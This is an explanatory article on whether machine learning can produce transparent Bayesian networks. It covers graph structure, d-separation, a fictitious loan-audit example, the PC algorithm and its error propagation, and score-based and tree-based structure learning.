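# Can machine learning learn transparent structures such as Bayesian networks?

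## What is a Bayesian network, and why is it called transparent?

A Bayesian network is a probability model in the form of a diagram. Each variable is a node, arrows join the variables that depend directly on one another, and a table at each node holds its probabilities. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the name in 1985. Kevin Murphy explains in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* that "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which programs use to compute answers from the network. Using a Bayesian network does not commit anyone to Bayesian statistics. Engineers and scientists have since applied the networks to tasks such as medical diagnosis, fault-finding, speech recognition and the analysis of gene activity.

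At first, people built Bayesian networks by hand. Later, researchers in machine learning, where programs fit models to data, found ways to infer both the arrows and the probabilities from records. Bayesian networks have a reputation for transparency because a reader can see which variables depend on which. A large neural network is usually a black box, meaning that anyone can observe its inputs and outputs but its internal numbers mean little to a reader. The difference matters to people who check programs that grant loans or suggest diagnoses. It is less clear that Bayesian networks deserve this reputation when a program, rather than an expert, has chosen the arrows.

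### Nodes, arrows and tables

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses an example with five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from season to rain and to sprinkler, from both of these to wet, and from wet to slippery. A variable with an arrow into another is its parent, so rain and sprinkler are the parents of wet. No path of arrows returns to its start, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Missing arrows also carry information. No arrow runs from season to slippery because, in this model, the season affects slipperiness only through other variables, such as wetness.

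A Bayesian network, then, is a DAG over a set of variables plus, for each variable, its probabilities given every combination of its parents' values. (For continuous quantities a regression equation on the parents can take the place of the table.) Together the graph and the tables fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, by multiplication:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = product over all i of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

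For the pavement this becomes:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probability of summer is 0.25. In summer, a day is dry with probability 0.9 and the sprinkler is running with probability 0.6. If the sprinkler is running and there is no rain, the pavement is wet with probability 0.9, and wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.7. The probability that all five things are true is the product of these numbers, about 0.085.

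This factorisation starts from an identity that holds for any variables in any order. The probability of a combination of values equals the probability of the first value, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. A Bayesian network shortens each factor by conditioning only on the variable's parents. It assumes that the other earlier variables add no information about that variable once the parents' values are known.

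The shortening greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. A complete table for ten yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, of which 1,023 are free, since all of them must sum to one. If no variable has more than two parents, each node's table has at most four rows, with one number per row. The network then needs at most 35 numbers, because the first variable in the order has no parents and needs one, the second can have one parent and needs two, and the remaining eight need four each. For thirty variables, the maximum is 115 numbers, compared with more than a billion for the complete table. The reduction depends on each variable having few parents. A variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, so twenty parents would mean a table of over a million rows. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, noted that experts often avoid such large tables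 by using stock patterns such as the "noisy OR", in which any one cause is likely to trigger the effect and only about k numbers are needed.

A person can also fill in the tables one at a time. As long as every row sums to one, the product of the tables is a valid probability distribution, and each question about the variables has a single answer. Other ways of assigning numbers to a graph are riskier. In Pearl's example, a person states the joint probabilities for each of the three pairs among three variables. The three statements will normally contradict one another, but if the person describes only two of the pairs, several models would fit.

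### Reading independences off the graph

Two variables are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows the values of certain others, learning one gives no information about the other. A reader can find such pairs from the graph, without using the tables, by tracing every path between the two variables, following arrows in either direction, and checking how the arrows meet at each node. In a chain (season → rain → wet) or a fork (rain ← season → sprinkler), knowing the middle variable closes the path. In a collider, where two arrows point into the same node (rain → wet ← sprinkler), the path is closed until someone learns the value of the middle variable or of anything downstream of it. If all the paths are closed, the two variables are independent given what the person knows. This rule is called d-separation.

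Rain and the sprinkler are independent for anyone who knows only the season, because knowing the season closes the path through season, and the path through the wet pavement is already closed. If a passer-by then reports that the pavement is slippery, this opens the collider at the wet pavement. Something must have made the pavement slippery, so learning that the sprinkler is off makes rain more probable. According to Pearl, the rule picks out exactly the independences that follow from the factorisation, and a program can apply it in time proportional to the number of arrows.

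These independences remain part of the model, as Pearl put it in 1986, "no matter how carelessly the numbers are assigned" in the tables. Someone inspecting one variable can also ignore most of a sparse graph, because the variable is independent of everything else given its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For the sprinkler, these are season, wet and rain, so the inspector can ignore slipperiness.

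Pearl also contrasts Bayesian networks, which model the environment, with rule-based programs and neural networks, which model a reasoning process. The arrow from rain to wet represents a fact about pavements, so someone who knows pavements but no programming can dispute or edit it. Pearl's *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry dated 1997, represents turning the sprinkler on by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler and fixing the sprinkler at "on". The arrow is deleted because turning the sprinkler on oneself does not suggest a dry season, as merely seeing it on would. Edits like this one require arrows that represent causes, which the definition of a Bayesian network does not itself require.

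### An early meaning of "transparent"

Pearl called reasoning in these networks "transparent" in 1986, in a narrower sense than is common now. He treated each node as a small processor that exchanges messages with its neighbours until the probabilities settle. He argued that people can understand the intermediate steps because each one combines information only from neighbours with related meanings, which makes them more confident in the result.

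His illustration is a murder trial with three suspects. The killer's identity affects who is likely to have held the weapon last, which affects the laboratory's fingerprint reading. Suppose the other testimony gives the three suspects chances of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 of having held the weapon last, and the laboratory's report supports them with strengths of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The node for the last holder multiplies each suspect's two numbers to get 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, then rescales the results to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 so that they sum to one. A juror could follow the arithmetic and see how much the witnesses and the laboratory each contributed to the conclusion.

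Pearl repeated the claim for a related method in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (1987). But this kind of simple message passing gives exact answers only when at most one path connects any two nodes. Even the pavement network fails that condition, because two paths connect rain and the sprinkler, one through the season and one through the wet pavement. Methods for general graphs merge nodes into clusters or work through cases one by one, and a juror would find their steps harder to follow. Exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

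### The loan example

In the trial, the person following the reasoning trusts the model and wants to understand one answer. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) instead describes an inspector who wants to test a suspicion. A bank uses a machine learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the program is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

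The chapter gives no figures, so the ones in this table are fictitious. They are based on the assumption that the program's only input is whether an applicant comes from a poor area.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants from poor areas | 60% | 20% |
| Approval rate, poor areas | 30% | 30% |
| Approval rate, elsewhere | 70% | 70% |
| Approval rate overall | 46% | 62% |

The last row follows from the others. For group A it is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%, and for group B it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%.

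The network is a chain, group → area → decision. An auditor starts at the decision and finds that its only parent is area. No arrow runs from group to decision, so the bank is right that the program does not use race directly. But the auditor can follow the arrow into area back to group, which shows that the decision still depends on group through area. The auditor can calculate the strength of this dependence from the tables. The groups differ by 40 percentage points in how often they come from poor areas, and the two kinds of area differ by 40 points in approval rate. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which accounts for the entire 16-point gap in approval between the groups.

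The auditor can also test the graph. In a chain, the two end variables are independent once the middle one is known, so among applicants from the same kind of area, the two groups should have equal approval rates. If the bank's records still show a gap among these applicants, the graph is wrong and some other path connects group to approval, perhaps through first names.

However, if the bank's program does not use race, its network has no node for race. The network would contain the area, the decision and whatever else the application form asks for, so the auditor would have to add race from other data to see the path from race to the decision. The bank's network does give a short list of the variables on which the decision directly depends, and the auditor can then check whether each one correlates with race.

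Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the case to compare methods. If the program is a complicated neural network, or the product of simulated evolution, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it judges applicants by race. A learner that uses decision trees (flow charts of simple questions) or Bayesian networks is in their view "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and may let an auditor discover the role of the address. They cite a statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman for this, but do not report a trial in which auditors tried both kinds of program. Their case is also easy because the bias comes from a single input, so an auditor could expose a neural network too, by changing the address on a test application and resubmitting it. A list of parents is more useful when the form has two hundred fields and nobody knows which one to change.

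Luke Muehlhauser discusses their passage in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. He describes what he calls a common view, though he doesn't claim it is the consensus. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and people can check a system further if they can inspect it, but the most useful AI methods are unfortunately among the hardest to inspect. Machine learning rates poorly by this standard, and Muehlhauser quotes safety engineers who are suspicious of neural networks. But he adds in a note that machine learning can also serve relatively "transparent" ends, "for example to learn the structure of a Bayesian network", and cites a chapter of Murphy's 2012 textbook.

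That note is one sentence long and puts "transparent" in quotation marks. According to another note, a network with hundreds of nodes and no human concepts attached to them may be no clearer than a large neural network. Still, the first note makes the definite claim that a program can take in data and return a model that people can read, a belief that has lasted. In *bnRep*, which presents a collection of published networks, Leonelli (2024) writes that "unlike black-box models" they offer "an intuitive, transparent structure".

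### Three senses of the word

Whether any of these writers is right depends on what a transparent model should let people do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three meanings of "transparent".

One is simulatability, which concerns the whole model. Given the inputs and parameters, a person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The loan network passes, since four percentages yield both approval rates. Lipton denied that any family of models passes simply because of its type, since a linear model with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. He also observed that a tree may be enormous even though a single prediction follows only one of its branches.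 Conversely, a Bayesian network may have only a few small tables, yet one answer can require a sum over all combinations of the unobserved variables, and twenty unobserved yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. Good algorithms avoid most of that work when the graph is sparse, but a person calculating by hand may not.

Decomposability means that each part of the model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, has an intuitive explanation. Bayesian networks have a stronger claim to this kind of transparency than to the others. An entry in a table is the probability of a named event in named circumstances, such as a 30% chance of loan approval given a poor area, and a loan officer can challenge it without looking at the rest. This holds only if the reader understands what the variables mean, and Lipton rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered.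 He also warns that in a linear model, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A table entry in a Bayesian network likewise depends on which parents the node has. If income is added as a second parent of the loan decision, the 30% is replaced by a separate probability for each income level.

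Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on new data, but he found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. In a Bayesian network, if the arrows are already fixed and the data are complete, the standard way to estimate a table is to count. For example, the estimated probability of approval for applicants from poor areas is the number of them approved divided by their total number. Learning the arrows is much more complicated, and several different graphs may fit the same data equally well.

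Later writers have kept Lipton's three labels but changed the meaning of the last, algorithmic transparency. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Arrieta and colleagues use it to mean that a user understands how the model gets from an input to an output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also applies the term to that path. Lipton's meaning is more useful for learned networks, because it covers where the arrows came from. Arrieta and colleagues list Bayesian models, linear regression and decision trees among the models that can meet all three standards. They add that a model may lose simulatability and decomposability if its variables become too complex or cumbersome. This is their expert judgement about a family of models, and they did not measure what readers of a particular network understood.

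### Hand-built and learned networks

A person wrote down the networks for the pavement, the murder trial and the loan. Pearl described how an expert does this by putting the variables in some order and adding them one at a time, deciding which earlier variables directly influence each new one and how strongly. No step requires the expert to judge the rest of the graph, and the result is still consistent.

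The order of the variables strongly affects how readable the graph is. Pearl's example is a set of coins and a detector that fires if any coin lands heads. With ten coins placed before the detector, the graph has ten arrows, one from each coin. If the detector comes first, every node connects to every other, with 55 arrows in all, although the coins and the detector behave exactly as before. People seldom draw the second graph. Pearl suggested that this is because they habitually order events from cause to effect, and so tend to agree on the graph. Much of a hand-built network's transparency therefore comes from its author, who chose and named the variables, put them in a sensible order and had a reason for each arrow.

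Bayesian networks became popular in expert systems as a way to encode what specialists know. When David Heckerman wrote *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* in the 1990s (reposted in 2020), researchers had recently developed methods for learning the networks from data. Heckerman lists the ease of combining expert knowledge with data as one of their advantages. Leonelli gathered 214 networks from more than 150 publications and recorded whether each one's graph and probabilities came from data, experts or another source. In practice, he writes, many models take their structure from experts and their probabilities from data. Because people drew the arrows in these models, their clarity is not evidence that a program can find readable arrows by itself.

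Structure learning is the task of inferring from data which arrows the graph has. Filling in the tables once the arrows are known is a separate task. The program receives a set of records, one row per applicant or patient, and the column headings still provide meaningful names if a human chose them. Each arrow is there because a dependence in the data passed a statistical test or improved a score, not because an expert gave a reason for it. To recover the loan network, a program would have to detect from the records alone that group and decision vary together, and that this connection disappears among applicants from the same kind of area.

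## How can an algorithm find the structure in data?

A learning program can get evidence about the arrows from a table of records in two ways. It can test which variables are independent, both overall and with other variables held fixed, and rule out the graphs that imply otherwise. Or it can score each candidate graph by how well it fits the records and look for the highest-scoring one. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) describes 74 algorithms, most of which use tests, scores or both.

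### Testing for independence

Suppose a program has 100 records of two yes-or-no variables, A and B. Both are "yes" in 40 records and both are "no" in another 40. In 10 records only A is "yes", and in the last 10 only B is. Each variable is "yes" half the time, so if the two were independent, each of the four combinations should turn up about 25 times. A common measure of the gap between the observed and expected counts is the G² statistic:

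G² = 2 × sum over all combinations of observed × ln(observed / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and G² is 38.5. If A and B were independent, G² would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of samples, so the program treats them as dependent. The 5% is the significance level, which the user chooses. An older statistic, chi-squared, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected and gives 36, which leads to the same result.

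To hold a third variable fixed, the program splits the records by that variable's value, calculates expected counts within each part and adds up the results. In the loan example, it compares the two groups' approval rates among applicants from poor areas, and then among the rest. Holding several variables fixed means splitting the records by every combination of their values. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 parts, so a thousand records average less than one per part and the test can detect almost nothing.

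For continuous measurements, programs usually apply Fisher's z test to the correlation that remains after adjusting for the other variables. This test assumes straight-line relationships and bell-shaped noise. More flexible tests exist, but *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) cites a proof that every test needs some assumptions. A test that kept its false-alarm rate at 5% for every continuous distribution would have no power to detect any dependence.

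When a test result falls below the threshold, the program concludes that the variables are independent. Statisticians usually warn against this, because the result means only that the records do not show a dependence. With few records, the program will therefore miss real connections.

### The PC algorithm

The best-known algorithm based on tests is PC, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991 and which takes its name from their first names. An earlier method, SGS, tested every pair of variables with every possible set of the others held fixed. For 20 variables that could mean almost 50 million tests, many of them on hopelessly thin slices of data. PC usually needs far fewer:

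1. Join every pair of variables with an edge, which is a line without a direction.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that appear independent. Test the surviving pairs again with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on, choosing these variables only from the pair's current neighbours. For each deleted edge, record the set of variables that was held fixed.
3. Look for trios X – Z – Y in which no edge joins X and Y. If Z is not in the set recorded for X and Y, make Z a collider by pointing both arrows into it.
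4. Give a direction to any remaining edge for which the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose PC receives many records from Pearl's pavement network and every independence test gives the right answer. PC starts with an edge between every pair of the five variables, ten in all. It removes none before holding a variable fixed, because the season affects all the other variables and no pair is independent. Holding one variable fixed lets PC remove four edges, because rain and sprinkler are independent given the season, and slipperiness is independent of season, rain and sprinkler given wetness. PC removes the edge between season and wetness when it holds both rain and sprinkler fixed. The five remaining edges are the ones in Pearl's network.

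PC then directs the edges. It separated rain from sprinkler by holding only the season fixed, not wetness, so it draws rain → wet ← sprinkler. The edge between wet and slippery must point towards slippery, since the other direction would make a new collider. The two edges at season stay undirected because three graphs fit the same tests, and in two of them rain or the sprinkler affects the season.

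Two coins can illustrate the rule for colliders. Let X and Y be independent fair coins, and let Z be a light that is on if either coin lands heads. If the state of the light is unknown, X is heads with probability 1/2, whatever Y is. If the light is known to be on, three of the four combinations remain possible and X is heads in two of them, so the probability rises to 2/3. If Y then turns out to be tails, X must be heads. Learning that the light is on has therefore made the coins dependent.

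In the records, the two coins, X and Y, are independent at first but become dependent once the state of the light, Z, is known. A chain or a fork through the light would produce the opposite pattern, so both arrows must point into Z. The PC algorithm reaches the same answer because it finds X and Y independent without holding anything fixed, so Z is not in the set of variables it records as separating them.

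Averin and colleagues consider this kind of learning transparent because a user can trace every deleted edge to a particular test. This is close to what Lipton meant by algorithmic transparency. A user who wonders why no arrow joins season and slippery can look up the test, see that it held wetness fixed, and rerun it on new records. Training a neural network does not produce a comparable list of reasons.

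### How one wrong test spreads

But PC treats each test result as final and relies on it when choosing later tests and arrow directions, so one error can lead to many. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (Faller and Janzing, 2025) gives an example in which the number of resulting errors can be made arbitrarily large. In a version with seven variables, the true arrows run X5 → X4 → X3 → X2 → X1, and X1 has arrows to both X0 and Z. This graph has no colliders, so with perfect tests PC would return all six edges without directions.

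Now suppose that one test fails to detect the dependence between X0 and Z. PC deletes the edge between them, which is correct, since neither directly affects the other. But it records that it separated them without holding anything fixed, when it should have had to hold X1 fixed, so it makes X1 a collider, with arrows coming in from X0 and Z. To avoid another collider, it then has to point the next edge from X1 to X2, the one after that from X2 to X3, and so on up the chain, so that all six arrows end up backwards.

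A miss like this can easily happen. If the variables joined by each arrow have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between X0 and Z is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In 400 records, a correlation of 0.09 gives a Fisher's z statistic of 1.8, just short of the 1.96 needed at the 5% level, while a correlation of 0.3 gives 6.2. The program would have overwhelming evidence for every edge but get every direction wrong, and the finished graph would show no sign of the error.

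Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, give a milder example with familiar variables. In their simulated data, education and race affect occupation, while occupation and education affect income. Correct test results would determine the direction of all four edges. But one of the 23 tests they ran wrongly indicated that education and race are independent given occupation, and a variant of PC then left some edges undirected. Their own program ranks the test results by strength and discards the weakest until the rest are consistent with some DAG. In this example it recovered the true graph.

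Some further tests repeat an earlier mistake instead of catching it. Faller and Janzing consider a graph with one arrow, from X to Y, and a third variable Z that is connected to neither. Suppose Y and Z happen to be correlated in the sample. PC will test them again with X held fixed, but X has nothing to do with Z, so holding it fixed cannot remove the accidental correlation, and PC keeps the false edge between Y and Z. An auditor who saw both tests in the log might count them as two pieces of evidence, although the second result follows almost automatically from earlier ones.

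PC's shortcuts cause errors of their own. A wrongly deleted edge shortens the list of neighbours that PC can hold fixed, so it may be unable to separate another pair. A wrongly kept edge leads to extra tests, and as *From Guess2Graph* (2025) points out, each one is another chance to delete a true edge by accident. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, describe a four-variable network in which two influences of X1 happen to cancel out, so PC deletes the edges linking X1 to X3 and X4. PC would have to hold X1 fixed to separate X3 from X4, but X1 is no longer a neighbour of either, so PC never runs that test and keeps a false edge between X3 and X4 however many records it has.

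Conflicting test results can also make PC produce a graph that cannot be completed into a DAG. Jahn and colleagues propose a version that runs more tests, marks directions as ambiguous when the results conflict, and always produces a graph that corresponds to at least one DAG. For linear relationships with bell-shaped noise, they also prove a limit on the expected share of false claims, under a much weaker assumption about coincidental cancellations than PC needs. They tried it on 10,000 measurements of 11 variables from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose true graph is known. It marked many directions as ambiguous, so its output had fewer false arrows but was also less informative.

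Even the order of the columns in the data file can change PC's answer, since an early deletion affects which tests come next. PC-stable, a 2014 revision, updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all the tests of a given size. Kitson and colleagues explain that it also identifies colliders by a majority of the sets that separate a pair, instead of by the first one found. The order of the columns then no longer affects the answer, though the tests can still be wrong.

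More data helps, but it does not remove all the errors. At a fixed 5% significance level, a test will wrongly find a dependence between independent variables about one time in twenty, however large the sample. *PAIR-CI* (2026) explains that this is why the proof that PC eventually finds the right answer requires the level to shrink as the number of records grows. *CasualSynth* (2026) reports a run of PC on ALARM, a standard test network about monitoring hospital patients. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the number of false and missing edges only from 12 to 9, and the remaining errors were in the same two parts of the network as before.

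A single PC graph is therefore a weak basis for claims about individual arrows. In *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 datasets from 20 random networks with ten variables each, and the single graph from PC often failed to match the true one. Their method runs PC 1,000 times with a little random noise added to the tests, then reports how far the resulting graphs spread around the original. The true graph falls within that range much more often than it matches the single graph. The range shows users which results depend on a borderline test result, but they have to read many graphs instead of one.

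### Scoring whole graphs

An algorithm can instead judge a graph as a whole. It can start with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the records when its tables fit them as closely as possible. For the 100 records of A and B, a network without an arrow gives each variable's value a probability of 0.5, so every record has probability 0.25 and the log-likelihood is 100 × ln 0.25 = −138.6.

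An arrow from A to B lets the table for B assign probability 0.8 to B matching A. Each of the 80 matching records then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and each of the other 20 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The log-likelihood is 80 × ln 0.4 + 20 × ln 0.1 = −119.4. The arrow raises the log-likelihood by 19.3, which is exactly half of G², so the test and the score measure the same dependence.

Log-likelihood alone is not enough to choose a graph, because adding an arrow never lowers it. The arrow enlarges one variable's probability table, and the larger table can always repeat the old probabilities. A program that only maximised fit would therefore connect every variable to every other. The usual remedy is to score each graph by the probability of the records averaged over all possible values of its tables, instead of the probability at the best-fitting values.

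Consider one extra probability in a table, and suppose that any value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. Only values close to the best one make the records likely. The width of that range shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, because estimates from larger samples are more precise. The average is therefore roughly the best value multiplied by a constant over √N. Taking logarithms turns this into a deduction of ½ ln N, plus a constant that matters less and less as N grows. With one deduction for each free number in the tables, the result is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

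BIC = log-likelihood − (F / 2) × ln N

F is the number of free numbers. A variable with r possible values and q combinations of its parents' values contributes (r − 1) × q of them. The network without an arrow has two free numbers and the one with an arrow has three, because B now has a row for each value of A. With 100 records, the penalty for the extra number is ½ ln 100 = 2.3. Adding the arrow therefore raises the score by 19.3 − 2.3, or about 17 points. If the two graphs were equally plausible beforehand, this corresponds to odds of roughly 20 million to one in favour of the arrow.

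An arrow from B to A would get exactly the same score, because the probability of A times that of B given A equals the probability of B times that of A given B, and both graphs have three free numbers. The score is therefore strong evidence that A and B are connected, but no evidence about which affects the other.

BDeu, the most widely used Bayesian score, calculates the average exactly for one particular choice of prior beliefs. It behaves as if the program had already seen some imaginary records, spread evenly over all the combinations of values. The user chooses how many, and this number, N′, is the equivalent sample size. Each variable contributes the following, where Γ is the factorial function extended to fractions, N(j) counts the records with the j-th combination of parent values, and N(j,k) counts those among them in which the variable has its k-th value:

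sum over j of { ln [Γ(N′/q) / Γ(N(j) + N′/q)] + sum over k of ln [Γ(N(j,k) + N′/(rq)) / Γ(N′/(rq))] }

The choice of score can decide the result when the evidence is weak, but hardly matters when it is strong. The table compares the 100 records above with another 100 in which A and B match only 60 times. It also includes the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which deducts just one point per free number.

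| Method | Counts 40, 10, 10, 40 | Counts 30, 20, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| G² test at the 5% level (threshold 3.84) | 38.5, edge | 4.0, edge |
| AIC, gain from an arrow | +18.3, edge | +1.0, edge |
| BIC, gain from an arrow | +17.0, edge | −0.3, no edge |
| BDeu with N′ = 1 | +16.6, edge | −0.8, no edge |
| BDeu with N′ = 10 | +16.4, edge | +0.6, edge |

In the right-hand column, whether an arrow appears depends on a setting that few readers of the finished graph would see. The two BDeu rows agree with studies that Kitson and colleagues review, in which a larger N′ led to more arrows. Kitson and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Correia and others of 15 real datasets, none of which was large enough for the learned graph to stay essentially the same when N′ varied between 0.1 and 4.

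Scores have an advantage over PC when the evidence conflicts. A weak dependence changes the total by a point or two, which other evidence can outweigh, whereas in PC a single result just short of the threshold deletes an edge permanently. A user can also see how many points an arrow contributes. Both BIC and BDeu are sums with one term per variable, so a program that changes an arrow needs to recalculate only the terms for variables whose parents have changed. But a program can only rank the graphs it scores, and with more than a handful of variables there are too many to score them all.

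### Trees

The problem becomes easy if no variable may have more than one parent. The graph is then a tree, and C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed in 1968 how to find the best one. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals G² / 2N, so for A and B it is 38.5 / 200 = 0.193. The log-likelihood of a tree is a constant plus N times the total mutual information of its edges, so the best tree is the one with the highest total.

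A program can find that tree without trying the alternatives. It ranks all pairs of variables from strongest to weakest and adds an edge for each pair in turn, unless the edge would close a loop. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, which a computer can handle quickly. *Structure learning algorithms*, a manual page for the popular software package bnlearn, describes the result as the tree closest to the true distribution. The program can then choose any variable as the root and point the arrows away from it, because every root gives the same score.

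In the fictitious loan example, if the two groups are the same size, the mutual information is 0.086 between group and area, 0.079 between area and decision, and 0.013 between group and decision. The program accepts the first two pairs and rejects the third, because linking them would close a loop. This gives the correct chain, with area in the middle.

But a tree cannot contain a collider, because a collider has two parents. For the two coins and the light, the method would connect each coin to the light and produce a network that wrongly shows the coins as dependent. It would also have to drop at least one of the five arrows in the pavement network. A Chow-Liu tree is about as easy to read as a learned network can be, and the program always finds the best tree, though not necessarily the best network.

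### Combining tests and scores

Hybrid methods use tests to rule out some structures and a score to choose among the rest. The standard example is max-min hill-climbing, which Ioannis Tsamardinos and colleagues published in 2006. For each variable, the program builds a list of possible neighbours, one at a time. It measures each remaining candidate's association with the variable while holding fixed every subset of the neighbours chosen so far, and notes the weakest result. It then adds the candidate whose weakest association is strongest. Once the lists are complete, the program adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time to raise the score, but it can connect only variables that the first stage listed as possible neighbours.

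In its inventors' experiments, the method produced more accurate graphs than PC and some leading score-based methods of the time, and it could handle 1,000 variables. However, its second stage cannot restore an edge that the tests have wrongly ruled out. Later methods try to lose fewer edges this way. Kitson and colleagues describe H2PC, which combines several weak tests of neighbourhood to avoid missing edges. It produced more accurate graphs than max-min hill-climbing across ten networks with up to 1,836 variables, but took about ten times as long on large samples. Another method lets each variable have one extra parent from outside its list.

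### Filling in the tables

Once the arrows are chosen, the program can fill in the tables by counting, as in the loan example. These proportions are the table values that make the records most probable.

Simple proportions are unreliable when a row has few records. If a combination of parent values occurs three times and the outcome never follows, the estimate is zero, and the network will treat the outcome as impossible in that case. If the combination never occurs, the proportion is undefined. Programs can avoid both problems by adding imaginary records, as BDeu does. With one imaginary record for each of the two possible outcomes, zero out of three becomes (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. This is more sensible, but in a sparse row the estimate comes mostly from the prior, not the data. An auditor reading the table should therefore also ask for the number of records behind each row.

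Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so many rows soon have few records. BIC counters this by subtracting points for every row. With 1,000 records, it subtracts about 3.5 points for each free number, so eight yes-or-no parents, which add 255 numbers, lower the score by about 880 points. Predicting a yes-or-no variable perfectly can raise the score by at most 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 points. BIC would therefore give a higher score to no parents than to all eight, even if all eight mattered.

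The penalty thus helps keep a learned network readable by holding down the number of arrows and the size of the tables. But a short list of parents may reflect the amount of data more than the world, since the same program might add parents if it had more records.

### Software

Most users rely on free packages for the programming languages R and Python. In February 2026, Averin and colleagues compared the test-based methods in six of these packages. All six offer PC or PC-stable and let users supply prior knowledge, such as which arrows to forbid. The table also shows which packages include Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a relative of PC that allows for common causes missing from the records.

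| Package | Language | FCI | Log of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| bnlearn | R | no | yes |
| pcalg | R | yes | yes |
| MXM | R | no | no |
| causal-learn | Python | yes | yes |
| pgmpy | Python | no | no |
| gCastle | Python | no | no |

Of these packages, bnlearn covers most of the methods described here, including score-based hill-climbing, max-min hill-climbing and Chow-Liu trees. The last column matters most to an auditor. For any run of PC, an auditor could in principle trace a removed edge back to the test that removed it, but three of the six packages do not keep the results needed to do so.

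## How do programs search so many possible structures?

With a score, a program can compare any two graphs, but it can rarely compare them all. Three variables allow 25 DAGs, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. Kitson and colleagues cite a 1973 formula by R. W. Robinson that builds each count from the smaller ones:

G(n) = sum over i from 1 to n of (−1)ⁱ⁻¹ × C(n, i) × 2ⁱ⁽ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁾ × G(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i variables out of n, and G(0) is 1. Every DAG has at least one variable without parents. The formula counts the ways to choose i such variables and to include or omit an arrow from each of them to each of the others. The signs alternate to correct for counting the same DAG more than once. For three variables, the formula gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. For ten, it gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, and a computer scoring a billion graphs a second would need more than 130 years to score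 them all.

| Variables | DAGs | Orderings of the variables | Subsets of the variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 120 | 32 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10⁷² | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 |

The numbers in the last two columns also grow quickly, but much more slowly than the number of DAGs, so several search methods work with orderings or subsets.

### What the hardness results rule out

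David Chickering proved in the 1990s that finding the highest-scoring network is NP-hard. According to Kitson and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard even if each variable can have at most three parents and the program can look up any score instantly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find the best network for every set of scores in time that grows polynomially with the number of variables.

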